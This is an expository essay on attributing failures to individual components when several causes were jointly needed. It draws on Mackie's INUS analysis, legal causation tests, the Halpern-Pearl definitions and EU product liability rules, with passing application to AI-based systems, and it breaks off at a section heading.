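# Attributing system failures to individual components when several causes were jointly needed

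## A house fire: what it means for one component to have caused a failure

Causal attribution means tracing an outcome back to its causes. Engineers do it after a breakdown and courts do it after an injury, and both often name a single cause even when the outcome required several. That cause is usually a component, meaning any separable part of a system that someone can change or remove. In a system built around an AI model, the components include the model, the reward signal used to train it, its prompt, its permissions, the compiler that prepares its code for the hardware, and the person who is supposed to check its output. Joint causes are conditions that produce a failure together, when none of them would have produced it without the others. It is hard to say what an investigator can justifiably claim about any one of them.

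In his influential paper *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie imagined a house that catches fire but does not burn down completely. Experts investigate and conclude that an electrical short circuit at a certain spot caused the fire. Mackie asked exactly what they were claiming.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never occurs without it, and sufficient if the result always occurs with it. Oxygen, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, is necessary for human life but far from sufficient. The experts knew when they wrote their conclusion that the short circuit was neither necessary nor sufficient for the fire. A short circuit somewhere else or an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. And this short circuit would have burned nothing without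 flammable material nearby, or if an automatic sprinkler had stood in the right place.

A lawyer might answer with the but-for test, under which X was a cause of the failure if the failure would not have happened without X. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that applying the test means to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". The short circuit passes this test because nobody had overturned an oil stove that night, so without the short circuit there would have been no fire. It is a but-for cause of this fire even though an overturned stove might have burned the house down on some other night without it. The Court added that events often have several but-for causes. In its example, one driver runs a red light, the other fails to signal a turn, and each is a but-for cause of the collision.

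Too many other things also pass this test. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a president's death required his grandmother to give birth to his mother, but nobody lists that birth among the causes of his death. The bricklayer who built the house passes too. Mackie's account is more specific, because it ties the short circuit to a particular set of conditions.

That set contained the short circuit, the flammable material, the absence of a suitably placed sprinkler and no doubt much else. Together they guaranteed the fire. Mackie borrows the term minimal sufficient condition for a set that guarantees the result and would no longer do so if any member were dropped. Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, uses a match to show why the set must be minimal. A hard enough strike, a dry head and oxygen are enough to light it. Those three and a song are also enough, but the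 guarantee holds without the song, so the longer list is not minimal and the singing is not a cause.

Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the result. The short circuit was insufficient because it would not have caused a fire on its own, but it was a necessary part because the rest of the set would not have caused one without it. The whole set was unnecessary because houses also burn in other ways, but it was sufficient once complete.

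Let P be the fire, A the short circuit, B the flammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler. (Mackie marks an absence with a bar over the letter.) ABC is one minimal sufficient condition of the fire. DEF might be another, made up of the overturned stove and the conditions it needs, and GHI a third. If every such fire has some sufficient condition, the formula "ABC or DEF or GHI or ..." is both necessary and sufficient for P, because the house burns exactly when all the conditions in at least one set are present. Mackie shortens this formula to (AX or Y), where X stands for the conditions that accompany A, here BC, and Y stands for "DEF or GHI or ...". A is an INUS condition of P if, for some X and some Y, (AX or Y) is necessary and sufficient for P while neither A nor X is sufficient by itself.

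Mackie says that a cause is "at least" an INUS condition because some causes meet a stronger condition. A might be sufficient without X, which gives (A or Y). AX might be the only route to the effect. Or A might be both necessary and sufficient, in which case the formula is just A.

The formula assumes a limited form of determinism, in which events of this kind must have some necessary and sufficient condition. Software that fails on one run and succeeds on the next with identical settings does not obviously fit. Either the runs differed in some way that nobody recorded, or the analysis has to use probabilities, which Mackie's paper does not do.

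### Four claims in one sentence

On this analysis, an expert who says that the short circuit caused the fire is usually making four claims at once:

1. The short circuit is at least an INUS condition of a fire like this one.
2. The short circuit happened.
3. Its partners, the X of the formula, were present: there was flammable material close by and no sprinkler in the right place.
4. Every route to the fire that does not include the short circuit was incomplete.

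In many cases, Mackie thought, disproving any one of them is enough to rebut the expert.

Fire investigators check all four, though not under these names. Whether a short circuit can ignite a given material is a question for fire science, and the answer applies to other houses too. NFPA 921, published by the National Fire Protection Association, is the main American guide to fire investigation. According to the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Factsheet for NFPA 921*, a hypothesis about the cause must include the ignition source, the first material ignited, the oxidant and the sequence of ignition, and investigators test it against the case data and the principles of fire science.

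Investigators have to go to the scene to establish that the short circuit happened. They begin with the place where the fire started, because that limits the number of possible ignition sources. Fire Engineering's *Fire Investigation Basics* lists arc mapping among the methods for finding the origin. The investigator plots the points where electrical arcs have damaged the wiring. Investigators also need evidence for each of the other conditions that the fire required. The National Fire Chiefs Council (NFCC), which publishes guidance for UK fire services, wants them to show that all the ingredients were present and explain how they relate to each other. It also tells them to record what is missing from the scene, so they would record the absence of a sprinkler.

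The NFCC warns that a box of matches in the debris does not prove that matches started the fire, and that the evidence has to allow the investigator to discount other possible causes. The AAFS is stricter and says investigators have determined the cause only if exactly one hypothesis survives testing.

Ruling out the alternatives is probably the weakest point in most real attributions. It is a negative claim that depends on how good the list of alternatives was, and the fire may have destroyed the evidence for some of them. The phrase "caused by a short circuit" doesn't show how thoroughly anyone checked the alternatives, since it can be used under different standards of proof. For routine incident records in the UK, the NFCC accepts the "most likely" cause, usually without detailed notes. A civil court requires proof on the balance of probability, and a criminal court requires proof beyond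 reasonable doubt.

In more complicated systems, it matters that Mackie excludes only the routes that leave A out. He explains why with a cricket example. A wicket-keeper who is also a good batsman is injured, so he cannot bat in the second innings, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match. The injury still caused the defeat, because it belongs to both routes.

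An investigator can have good evidence that a component was part of some sufficient set while having only a vague idea of X, the rest of that set. Mackie compares this to knowing that there is someone at the door without knowing who it is. Most causal knowledge is of this sort. A report that names one component may therefore omit others that were also needed, because nobody looked for them.

The University of Idaho's course notes *INUS Analysis of Causation* (2004) summarise an objection to this analysis by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. He argued that necessary and sufficient conditions make sense for kinds of event, but that it is hard to say what they mean for a single event, such as a particular short circuit on a particular night. If A already names that event, adding that A was present is redundant. Kim suggested keeping the formula for general statements. Investigators can accept this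 restriction because they take the general statements from fire science and then check the fire scene for the conditions those statements describe.

### Why the formula cannot pick one

The formula "ABC" treats the short circuit (A), the flammable material (B) and the absence of a sprinkler (C) alike. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. If nothing else could have started the fire, the house burns only when all three are present. Removing the short circuit, removing the flammable material or fitting a sprinkler would therefore have prevented the fire. Everything Mackie says about the short circuit is also true of the absence of a sprinkler.

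Mackie accepts that each member of the set "can equally be regarded as the cause". He considers it "quite arbitrary" to rank them as main and secondary, though people may call one the trigger and another a predisposing condition. The official vocabulary of fire investigation is closer to his formula than to the way his imaginary experts speak. NIST's *Fire Cause*, an entry in a lexicon of forensic terms, adopts the definition in NFPA 921: the "circumstances, conditions, or agencies that bring together a fuel, ignition source, and oxidizer". By that definition, a short circuit is part of a fire cause.

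The formula does single out a factor in one case, when every route to the effect includes it. The yellow fever virus is not sufficient for yellow fever, because some people are immune, but nobody gets the disease without it. Mackie notes that people therefore call the virus *the* cause of yellow fever, while they say only that eating sweets causes tooth decay, because teeth also decay in other ways. Short circuits are like sweets, because houses also catch fire in other ways.

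### Changing the question

Although the formula does not pick out one condition, we can sometimes do so by looking at what is being asked. Mackie's example is "What causes influenza?" Someone who asks this about human beings in general wants to know what separates people who catch influenza from those who do not, and the virus is a good answer. But the same question can also mean why, among people exposed to the virus, some fall ill and others do not. The virus cannot explain that difference because all of them were exposed to it, so the answer has to be something else, perhaps a difference in immunity.

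Mackie calls the background that the speaker holds fixed the causal field. Whatever belongs to the field is present in every case under comparison, so it cannot explain a difference between them or count as the cause. Most speakers say "A caused P" as shorthand for "A caused P in relation to the field F". Mackie's later book, *The Cement of the Universe* (1974), similarly describes the everyday concept of a cause as "what makes the difference in relation to some background" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*).

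His other example is a man with skin cancer. If we ask why the man has it now and did not have it before, the field is his own life, and a dose of radiation may be the cause. If we ask instead why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not, the radiation is part of the field, and the cause might be some feature of his constitution.

The experts were asking why the house caught fire on this occasion and not on others. Suppose the flammable material had been there for years and they counted it as part of the house. Then only the short circuit was new, so only the short circuit could be the answer. Now suppose a power surge had caused short circuits in every house in the street, and only this one burned. If a neighbour asked why this house burned and the others didn't, the answer would be the flammable material. Both answers are correct, and the facts about the house are the same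 in both cases.

Mackie says that it is in general arbitrary whether a feature counts as a condition or as part of the field, but it may not be treated as both at once. Companies and regulators can easily misunderstand each other here. A developer who takes the model as given and asks why its product failed this week will find something that changed this week, such as a new prompt. Taking the model as given rules it out as an answer. The inquiry is legitimate, but its result is not evidence that the model played no part. A reader who does not know what the developer held fixed will probably think it is.

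### Four questions

"What caused it?" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one answer is often no evidence for another.

*Was X a cause?* The but-for test and the INUS formula address this question, and the answer can be yes for many components. The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* describes a dispute among American lawyers over whether a discrimination claimant must prove that a forbidden motive was "a" but-for cause or "the" but-for cause. The Court's wording in *Bostock* was "a" but-for cause.

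*Was X the cause?* Calling one of several joint causes "the cause" and the others background conditions is causal selection. It can be justified by the choice of field, or in cases like yellow fever. Otherwise it reflects the interests and habits of whoever is choosing, which psychologists have studied. The committee behind NFPA 921 has become cautious about a related step, the classification of fire causes. NFPA Journal (2020) reports that the committee deleted the guide's chapter on classification, partly because the scientific method is difficult to apply to it, and now refers investigators who need guidance to other standards.

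*How large was X's share?* Apportionment means dividing responsibility for one outcome into shares, one for each cause. The INUS formula has no numbers in it, so it can't be used to calculate these shares. Removing the short circuit, the flammable material or the absence of a sprinkler would have prevented the whole fire. If we measured shares by what removal prevents, each of the three causes would therefore get 100 percent.

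*What should someone change?* This question is about future fires, and the answer depends on how much a remedy costs, how reliable it is and how many routes to a fire it blocks. The lack of a sprinkler may well be part of the stove route and several others, in which case a sprinkler would prevent more fires than new wiring. That is a good reason to buy one, but it does not make the lack of a sprinkler any more of a cause of this fire. Many investigations end with a root cause, meaning the cause at which the investigators stopped, usually because they expect that fixing it will prevent a recurrence. A root cause in this sense is a choice about what to change, though people often read it as a finding about what the cause was.

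### Four inferences

Investigators rarely observe causes directly. They remove and test things, imagine alternatives and count failures, and each method makes a particular inference tempting.

In an ablation, engineers remove or revert one component and observe whether the behaviour changes. If the failure stops, that component was part of what caused it, though other causes may also have been needed. Mackie worked out why the comparison proves this. Suppose a quiet night was the same as the night of the fire in every relevant respect except that there was no short circuit. There was no fire on the quiet night, so no route to a fire was complete, including any route without the short circuit. Since the two nights were otherwise alike, no route without the short circuit was complete on the night of the fire either. But the house burned, so some route was complete, and it must have included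 the short circuit.

This single comparison proves that the short circuit was at least an INUS condition, even if we know nothing about the other conditions. But it doesn't rule them out as causes. The flammable material was there on both nights, so it made no difference between them, but it was still a cause. Mackie says expressly that this reasoning identifies some relevant factors and does not exclude any as irrelevant. A successful ablation therefore shows that a component was a cause, but not that it was the only one.

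Even "X was a cause" depends on the two nights being alike in everything else. If several things changed together, the comparison shows only that there is a cause somewhere in the bundle. That can still be useful. People found out that wine makes them drunk before they found out that it was the alcohol. The worse case is a change that nobody noticed. Suppose the electrician cures the short circuit by switching off the mains, which also switches off an old heater. Mackie gives the pattern of evidence in letters, with K for the hidden factor. In terms of the house it looks like this:

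| Night | Flammable material | Short circuit | Heater on (K) | Fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fire | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mains off | yes | no | no | no |
| Later fire | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Later quiet night | yes | yes | no | no |

The sensible conclusion is that the heater caused both fires. The top two rows alone seem to show that the short circuit caused the first one, but the later observations remove any reason to believe this. On the later quiet night there is a short circuit and no fire, so the short circuit needs the heater. In the later fire, the heater is enough without the short circuit. This does not strictly refute the original conclusion, since some other set that includes the short circuit might still exist.

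A component that works when tested alone may still have been a cause of the failure. A short circuit above a bare concrete floor burns nothing, the flammable material had lain there harmlessly before the fire, and a house without a sprinkler can stand for a century. If harmlessness in isolation ruled out a cause, none of the three would be a cause and the fire would have had none. Testing a component in isolation can show that it is not sufficient, but Mackie's experts never claimed that the short circuit was. To show whether a component was a cause, the test has to include the other factors. The NFCC suggests something similar for larger fires, which is to clear the room, put the important items back where they stood, and check whether the damage and the development of the fire make sense.

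A component can have caused a failure even if the failure could have happened without it. The oil stove could have started a fire, but the expert claimed that every route other than the short circuit was incomplete that night, so this fire needed the short circuit. The objection that the failure could have happened anyway has more force when a second route really was complete, either because two sufficient sets of conditions operated together (overdetermination) or because one cut the other off (pre-emption). In those cases, the but-for test itself can fail to identify a cause.

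Failures can cluster where component X is present even if X didn't contribute most to them. Suppose a fire needs both straw and bad wiring. In a town where everyone keeps straw in the attic and a few houses have bad wiring, fires will cluster in the houses with bad wiring. If all the wiring is bad and only a few people keep straw, they will cluster in the houses with straw. The clustering therefore depends more on which cause is rarer in the town than on the relative importance of wiring and straw. X may also have contributed nothing, a possibility that creates a problem for Mackie's own formula.

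### The factory hooters

Every working day at five o'clock, factory hooters sound in Manchester, and a moment later workers in London go home. The hooters don't cause the Londoners to leave. Bertrand Russell used a version of this example in 1921. Mackie discussed it in *The Cement of the Universe* and found that his own analysis wrongly counted the hooters as a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) explains the problem in detail.

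Suppose that the Manchester hooters have sounded, that nothing except five o'clock could have set them off, and that everything in London, including the London hooters, is ready for the end of the working day. Together these three conditions guarantee that the London workers will leave, because it must be five o'clock. Without the Manchester hooters, the other two conditions would not guarantee this, since it might be three in the afternoon. The Manchester hooters are therefore an insufficient but necessary part of a sufficient condition, and the formula counts them as a cause.

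The hooters are good evidence that the Londoners are leaving, but they don't cause the departure. The two events have a common cause, the time of day, and an investigator can sometimes discover this from data without an experiment. The correlation between X and Y disappears once one takes W into account, so that Prob(X&Y|W) = Prob(X|W)Prob(Y|W). Papineau calls this pattern "screening off". Once we know it is five o'clock, hearing the hooters gives us no further information about whether the Londoners are leaving. This method works only if the investigator has thought of W and has a record of it.

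Mackie concluded that his theory was at best incomplete and that a cause must also have what he called causal priority. As a first approximation, one event is prior to another if an agent could in principle have prevented the second by preventing the first. Silencing the London hooters would keep people in London at work, but silencing the Manchester ones would not. This definition is close to what philosophers now call an interventionist view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses Judea Pearl's and James Woodward's versions of that view. An intervention on X is a change to X from outside that can affect the outcome only through X, and X is a cause if some such change would alter the outcome. Mackie's final definition of priority does not mention agents, and he did not think it succeeded.

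Baumgartner objects to interventions because, he argues, nobody can explain what an intervention is without already using the idea of a cause. He adds that volcanic eruptions on Saturn have causes too, though no human can interfere with them. Instead of using interventions, he prunes the formula further. Mackie removed redundant conditions from each route, and Baumgartner, following Graßhoff and May, also removes redundant routes. The Manchester route is complete only when the five o'clock route is too, so deleting the Manchester route still leaves every London departure accounted for. This solves the problem of the hooters only if five o'clock is on the list of factors. An investigator who has never thought of the time of day will keep Manchester in the formula. The theory is also still disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work from 2024 argues that it can either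 define causation in non-causal terms or handle the standard examples, but not both.

The charge of circularity seems much less serious when investigating failures than when defining causation, because an engineer can use causal knowledge she already has. She knows that flipping the switch silences the alarm, and she wants to know whether silencing it will prevent the crash that usually follows. If the system still crashes on schedule, the alarm was like the Manchester hooter and did not cause the crash. She does have to make sure that her intervention affects the crash only through the alarm, which the electrician who switched off the mains did not do.

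## Two fires that merge: when removing one cause would have changed nothing

In August 1918, according to a Minnesota landowner named Jacob Anderson, sparks from a locomotive set fire to a bog beside his land. The fire smouldered until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property. Great fires were sweeping through northeastern Minnesota that day, and one reached his land shortly afterwards. The railway company argued that fires of unknown origin had destroyed the property independently of the bog fire. A jury awarded Anderson $2,162.83, and the Supreme Court of Minnesota upheld the verdict in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920).

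The railway asked the trial judge to tell the jury that even if its fire had joined the others, it was not liable so long as the others had no responsible origin and were strong enough to do the damage anyway. The railway took this rule from an 1898 Wisconsin case, but the Minnesota court refused to adopt it. The court said that when fires from two railways' engines unite, both companies are liable even though either fire would have destroyed the property. Under the railway's rule, a company in the same position would escape liability merely because nobody knew who had started the other fire.

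American lawyers often cite *Anderson* as an example of two causes that were each enough on their own. Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, call this an error, because the court never required proof that the bog fire would have been enough. The court doubted that the evidence raised the question. In Anderson's version of events, the bog fire reached the property first. The textbook version is therefore better treated as a thought experiment in which fires A and B, each large enough to destroy a house, merge and destroy it.

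### Removing one fire at a time

Either fire would have burned the house down without the other, so neither was a cause under the but-for test. The dry fuel that both fires needed does pass the test, so an investigator who relied on the test would list the fuel as a cause but not the fires.

This is overdetermination, because two sufficient sets of conditions operated together. By contrast, the causes in Mackie's house fire were joint, since the short circuit would not have caused the fire without the flammable material. The weather and the fire in *Anderson* were also joint causes. The railway blamed an unusual drought and a wind that reached 76 miles an hour, and the court replied that neither could have destroyed the property without the fire. A large enough second fire, however, could have destroyed it without the first.

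Two faults in a computer system can be related in the same way. If either alone is enough to crash the system, it will still crash after an engineer reverts just one, so an engineer who ablates them one at a time will wrongly clear both. Before concluding from an unsuccessful ablation that a component played no part, the engineer has to rule out a second sufficient set.

Lawyers have tried to save the but-for test by describing the injury in more detail. Fire A alone might have left a different pattern of debris, which would make both fires necessary for the exact destruction that occurred. Wright and Puppe object that this method can make anything a cause. If the description of an injury includes the victim's hat, the hat becomes necessary for the injury under that description. The question being asked has to determine how the injury is described, and Anderson's claim was about the loss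 of his property, whatever the debris looked like.

Another proposal is to remove both fires at once. The house then survives, so the pair passes the but-for test. But the pair would also pass if fire A had burned the house down before fire B arrived, so passing doesn't show whether both fires did the damage. A group made up of the two fires and an irrelevant event, such as someone sneezing nearby, would pass too.

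In the Federal Court of Australia's *Understanding Causation and Attribution of Responsibility*, the Australian judge James Edelman argues that an event is never a cause of an outcome that would have happened anyway. He therefore accepts a result that other lawyers try to avoid, that neither fire caused the loss. On this view, a court that holds someone liable for one of the fires does so for policy reasons, not because it has found that the fire caused the loss. The position is consistent, but it leaves an investigator with no individual fire to report as a cause.

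### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré suggested a different test in 1959. Richard Wright, an American law professor, developed it in 1985 and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, X was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the result, but would not have been sufficient without X. X can therefore be a cause even if the result would have happened without it.

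For fire A, the test works as follows:

1. Choose a set that includes fire A and leaves out fire B: fire A, a wind blowing it towards the house, dry fuel in its path, too little rain or firefighting to stop it, and a house still standing when it arrives.
2. Check that all these conditions were present.
3. Check that together they were enough to destroy the house. In the thought experiment they were.
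4. Take fire A out of the set. Wind, dry fuel and a house do not start burning by themselves, so the set needed fire A.

Fire A was therefore a cause, and the same steps show that fire B was one too. Although the first set leaves out fire B, that fire still existed, so the investigator has to check that it did not interfere with fire A, for example by burning the fuel in A's path.

A NESS condition looks almost exactly like Mackie's INUS condition, but the two differ when used to explain a particular event. Mackie's expert made four claims about the short circuit, the last of which was that every route to the fire without it was incomplete. When two fires merge, that claim is false of both. The NESS test requires only the first three claims, so it can count each fire as a cause. Mackie preferred to say in such cases that the causes produced the result together but not individually. Wright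 and Puppe consider this illogical.

*The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* presents Wright as building on Mackie as well as on Hart and Honoré. But Hart and Honoré published before Mackie, who knew their work.

The NESS test also covers causes that were neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. Suppose three equal fires merge and destroy a house, and any two would have been enough. The house would have burned without fire 1, and fire 1 could not have burned it alone. Yet fires 1 and 2, with the usual conditions, form a set that is sufficient only with both of them. Fire 1 was therefore a cause, and so were the other two. The same reasoning applies to three votes for a measure that needed only two.

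Wright and Ingeborg Puppe, a German law professor who independently arrived at much the same test, disagree about unequal contributions. Suppose it takes a fire of size 2 to destroy the house, and a fire of size 2 merges with a fire of size 1. The large fire was both necessary and sufficient, but Wright still counts the small fire as a cause. He describes the large fire as "at least size 1", which is true, and under that description the small fire is needed to reach a total of 2. Puppe rejects this reasoning because the large fire met the requirement on its own.

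If Wright is correct, even a very small contribution can be a cause, and courts need some other reason to excuse the person who made it. American courts generally have a rule that limits liability for trivial contributions. The disagreement also matters to investigators, because "X was a cause under the NESS test" can mean that the failure needed something like X, or only that X added to a total that was already large enough.

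Often nobody knows how much each fire contributed. The trial judge in *Anderson* told the jury to ask whether the bog fire was a "material or substantial factor" in causing the damage. Wright and Puppe object that such phrases merely restate the question of causation and confuse it with the question of responsibility. Wright instead asks whether the fire helped to fulfil the conditions of a causal law, even if there was more fire than the law required. A fire that reached the house while it was still standing and added to the flames would count as a cause, and nobody would have to measure its contribution.

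Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, reported that most scholars considered Wright's analysis an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. The status of Wright's analysis in court is less settled. Wright (2023), in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*, claims that the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States increasingly use it, though he is assessing his own work. He and Puppe also cite *Burrage v. United States* (2014) as a case in which the U.S. Supreme Court insisted on the but-for test.

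### When one fire gets there first

Now suppose that fire A burns the house down at six o'clock and fire B reaches the ashes at seven. This is pre-emption, because fire A destroyed the house before fire B could. The but-for test again fails to identify fire A as a cause, because without it fire B would have burned the house down an hour later. But in this case hardly anyone would call fire B a cause.

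Mackie's treatment of pre-emption was weak. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) describes Mackie's example of two men who commit a crime that their boss would otherwise have sent others to commit. Mackie denied that the men's actions caused the crime to be committed. By the same reasoning, fire A did not cause the destruction of the house. Mackie did allow that such an action is a "producing cause" (roughly, one needed for the event to occur in its exact physical detail). Strevens replies that almost anything that physically influences the event meets this standard, including the gravitational pull of a heavy bystander.

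Strevens thinks Mackie's own theory offered him a better answer. The INUS analysis requires a set of true conditions that were together sufficient for the effect, but the set doesn't have to describe everything that happened. One such set contains fire A, the wind, the fuel and a house standing at six o'clock. Together these guarantee the destruction, and without fire A the rest do not, so fire A is a cause. Other true sets may include a backup that makes fire A redundant, but it only has to be needed in one set to count as a cause.

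A corresponding set for fire B would have to include a house standing at seven o'clock. No house was standing then, so the set contains a false condition and does not count. Fire B's route was therefore incomplete. The expert's fourth claim is true of fire A because it concerns only the routes that were complete that evening. The but-for test still fails, because fire B's route would have been completed without fire A.

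Strevens himself points out a gap in this defence. Suppose a woman has resolved to smash a jar in ten minutes if it is still intact, and she is certain to succeed. Someone else breaks it first. Her resolution alone guaranteed that the jar would end up broken, and every condition in that short list is true. Under Mackie's formula, her resolution is therefore a cause, even though she never touched the jar.

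Strevens solves this problem by requiring the conditions to be causally sufficient. Each step in the reasoning from the conditions to the result must correspond to a causal connection, and no such connection ran from the woman's resolution to the broken jar. The same requirement excludes the Manchester hooters, because their sound does not reach London. Wright similarly distinguishes conditions that merely guarantee a result from conditions that complete a causal process leading to it.

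The theory now takes causal connections for granted, so it no longer explains what causation is. Strevens also assumes that the processes are deterministic. The first limitation is easier for an investigator to accept than for a philosopher, because the investigator can get the connections from fire science or the system's logs.

Strevens is less definite about fires that merge. Mackie's formula makes each a cause. But if an investigator deletes every unnecessary detail from the list, it reduces to something like "a large enough fire reached the house", which is true of both fires and does not specify either. He suggests, though only as a sketch, that this explains why people hesitate over such cases.

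### The same fires in equations

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl approached the problem with structural models, which list the variables that matter and give an equation for how each depends on the others. For the merging fires, let A be 1 if fire A occurs, B be 1 if fire B occurs, and F be 1 if the house is destroyed. Each is 0 otherwise. The equation is F = A or B, and in this case all three variables are 1. The notation [A ← 0] means setting A to 0 by intervention and recalculating the rest.

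In Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions, here in slightly simplified form:

- **AC1:** X = x and φ both happened.
- **AC2:** For some other value x′ and some set of variables W held at values w, [X ← x′, W ← w] makes φ false. The values w are the contingency. If W is empty, this is the but-for test.
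- **AC3:** X is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions. X can be a group of variables, and this condition removes a sneeze from the group.

The versions of the definition differ in which contingencies AC2 allows. The original 2001 version lets W take values that it did not actually have. As a safeguard, it requires that restoring X to x makes φ true again while the contingency stays in place. Halpern and Pearl tightened this safeguard in 2005, after Hopkins and Pearl had published a counterexample. In the modified 2015 version, Halpern allows W to take only the values that it actually had, which makes the safeguard unnecessary.

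The model is F = A or B. Under the original definition, we can hold B at 0, although fire B was burning. Then [A ← 0, B ← 0] gives F = 0, and restoring A to 1 gives F = 1, so fire A is a cause, and by symmetry so is fire B. Under the modified definition, we can hold B only at its actual value, 1, and then F stays at 1 whatever we do to A, so neither fire alone is a cause. Changing both gives F = 0, and neither change is enough by itself, so the pair is minimal and is the cause, with each fire a part of it.

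Suppose instead that F = A and B, so the house burns only if both fires reach it. Then [A ← 0] gives F = 0 without any contingency, so fire A is a but-for cause, and so is fire B. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all the versions. The pair is not a cause under any of them, because it is not minimal.

Modeling pre-emption requires more variables. Let HA mean that fire A burns the house and HB that fire B does, with HA = A, HB = B and not HA, and F = HA or HB. In fact, HA is 1 and HB is 0. Under the modified definition, we can hold HB at 0 because fire B did not burn the house. Then [A ← 0, HB ← 0] gives F = 0, so fire A is a cause. Setting B to 0 does not change F under any permitted contingency, so fire B is not a cause. Halpern's example of two children throwing rocks at a bottle has the same structure.

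| Case | But-for test | NESS test | Original Halpern-Pearl | Modified Halpern-Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fires needed | each is a cause | each is a cause | each is a cause | each is a cause |
| Either fire enough, and they merge | neither | each is a cause | each is a cause | the pair is the cause, each fire a part |
| Fire A arrives first | neither | fire A only | fire A only | fire A only |

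The modified definition counts two fires as two causes if both were needed to burn the house down, but together as one cause if either was enough. This may seem backwards, but it makes more sense as an account of how much would have had to be different to save the house. Stopping either fire would have saved it in the first case, while the second required stopping both. Hana Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility uses a count of this kind.

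The disagreement between the versions is partly about words. Halpern says that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under his modified definition, and he proves that any such part is a cause under the two earlier versions. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), Halpern had already identified conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition, and all the examples he and Pearl had considered met them.

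The choice of variables is a more serious difficulty. Without HA and HB, the pre-empted fire and the merging fires have the same model, F = A or B, so every version of the definition gives the same result for both. A log that records only which faults were present and whether the system failed has the same limitation. To find out whether one fault pre-empted another, engineers also need a record of what happened between the faults and the failure.

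### Liability without a single cause

Courts can often avoid choosing between causes. Under joint and several liability, which the Minnesota court described for two railways, the injured person can recover the whole loss from any liable party, who may then be able to claim a contribution from the others. The injured person does not have to prove which fire was the cause or how large each share was, but the court still has to find that each defendant's fire was a cause.

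A court can also accept that a defendant's conduct was a cause and still refuse to award damages. Wright and Puppe describe a "no worse off" limit, which can excuse a defendant if something nobody was responsible for would almost certainly have caused the same injury anyway. They say people often confuse this limit on responsibility with the but-for test. A judgment for the defendant is therefore weak evidence that a component was not a cause.

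The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, keeps joint and several liability for defective products. Article 12 applies it to operators liable for the same damage and leaves contribution between them largely to national law. Mondaq's *Navigating The Evolving Product Liability Landscape* explains that products now expressly include software and AI systems, and that makers can be liable for defects that arise after sale through updates under their control. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component made that product defective. Under Article 13, a company cannot reduce its liability because a third party's act also contributed to the damage, though a court may reduce it if the injured person was at fault.

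The injured person does not have to show fault. *Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) notes that they must still prove a defect and its causal link to the damage. Article 10 makes this easier. A court presumes the link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions. A presumed link establishes only that the defect was a cause. The Directive does not define a causal link, so a court faced with two defects that would each have been enough to cause the damage still has to decide which test of causation to use.

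The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had adopted its legislation by June 2026, while ten other countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, had published draft bills. The drafts already differ in places, even though the Directive generally forbids stricter or more lenient national rules. Older products remain under the previous rules, but a substantial modification or update after 9 December 2026 may bring them under the new ones.

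## The height of a corn plant: dividing one outcome into shares

When one railway has paid for an entire burned house, it may ask the other for a contribution, and a court then has to decide how much. Engineers make a similar judgement when they write that a failure was "mostly" due to one component. Both the court and the engineers assume that the outcome divides into parts, one for each cause, which is true of some outcomes but not of many others.

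### Gravity and electricity

The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the difference in *Apportioning causal responsibility* (2010), first published in 1988. He asked whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics can answer this because Newton's law gives the force due to mass, Coulomb's law gives the force due to charge, and the two forces add. If both act in the same direction, and gravity alone would accelerate the particle at 6 metres per second squared and electricity alone at 4, together they accelerate it at 10. Gravity adds 6 whether or not the electric force is acting, so its share is 60 percent.

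Sober's other example is a corn plant, whose height depends on its genes and its environment. The plant can't grow without genes or without water and air, so we can't attribute some of its centimetres to genes and the rest to the environment. The geneticist Richard Lewontin had made the same point with bricks in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006), a reprint of a 1974 paper. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can count how many each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't work out who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks.

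A cause's contribution is its part in what actually happened, while the difference it made is found by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. For the particle, the two are the same. They differ in cases of pre-emption, such as when Sherlock Holmes shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands ready to shoot if Holmes does not. Holmes's bullet did all of the killing, but it made no difference to whether Moriarty died. For the corn plant, there is no answer to how much each cause contributed, but we can say how much difference a cause made once somebody names the alternative. Sober concluded that "there is no such thing as the way science apportions causal responsibility", because different sciences understand the problem differently.

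### Variation in a field of corn

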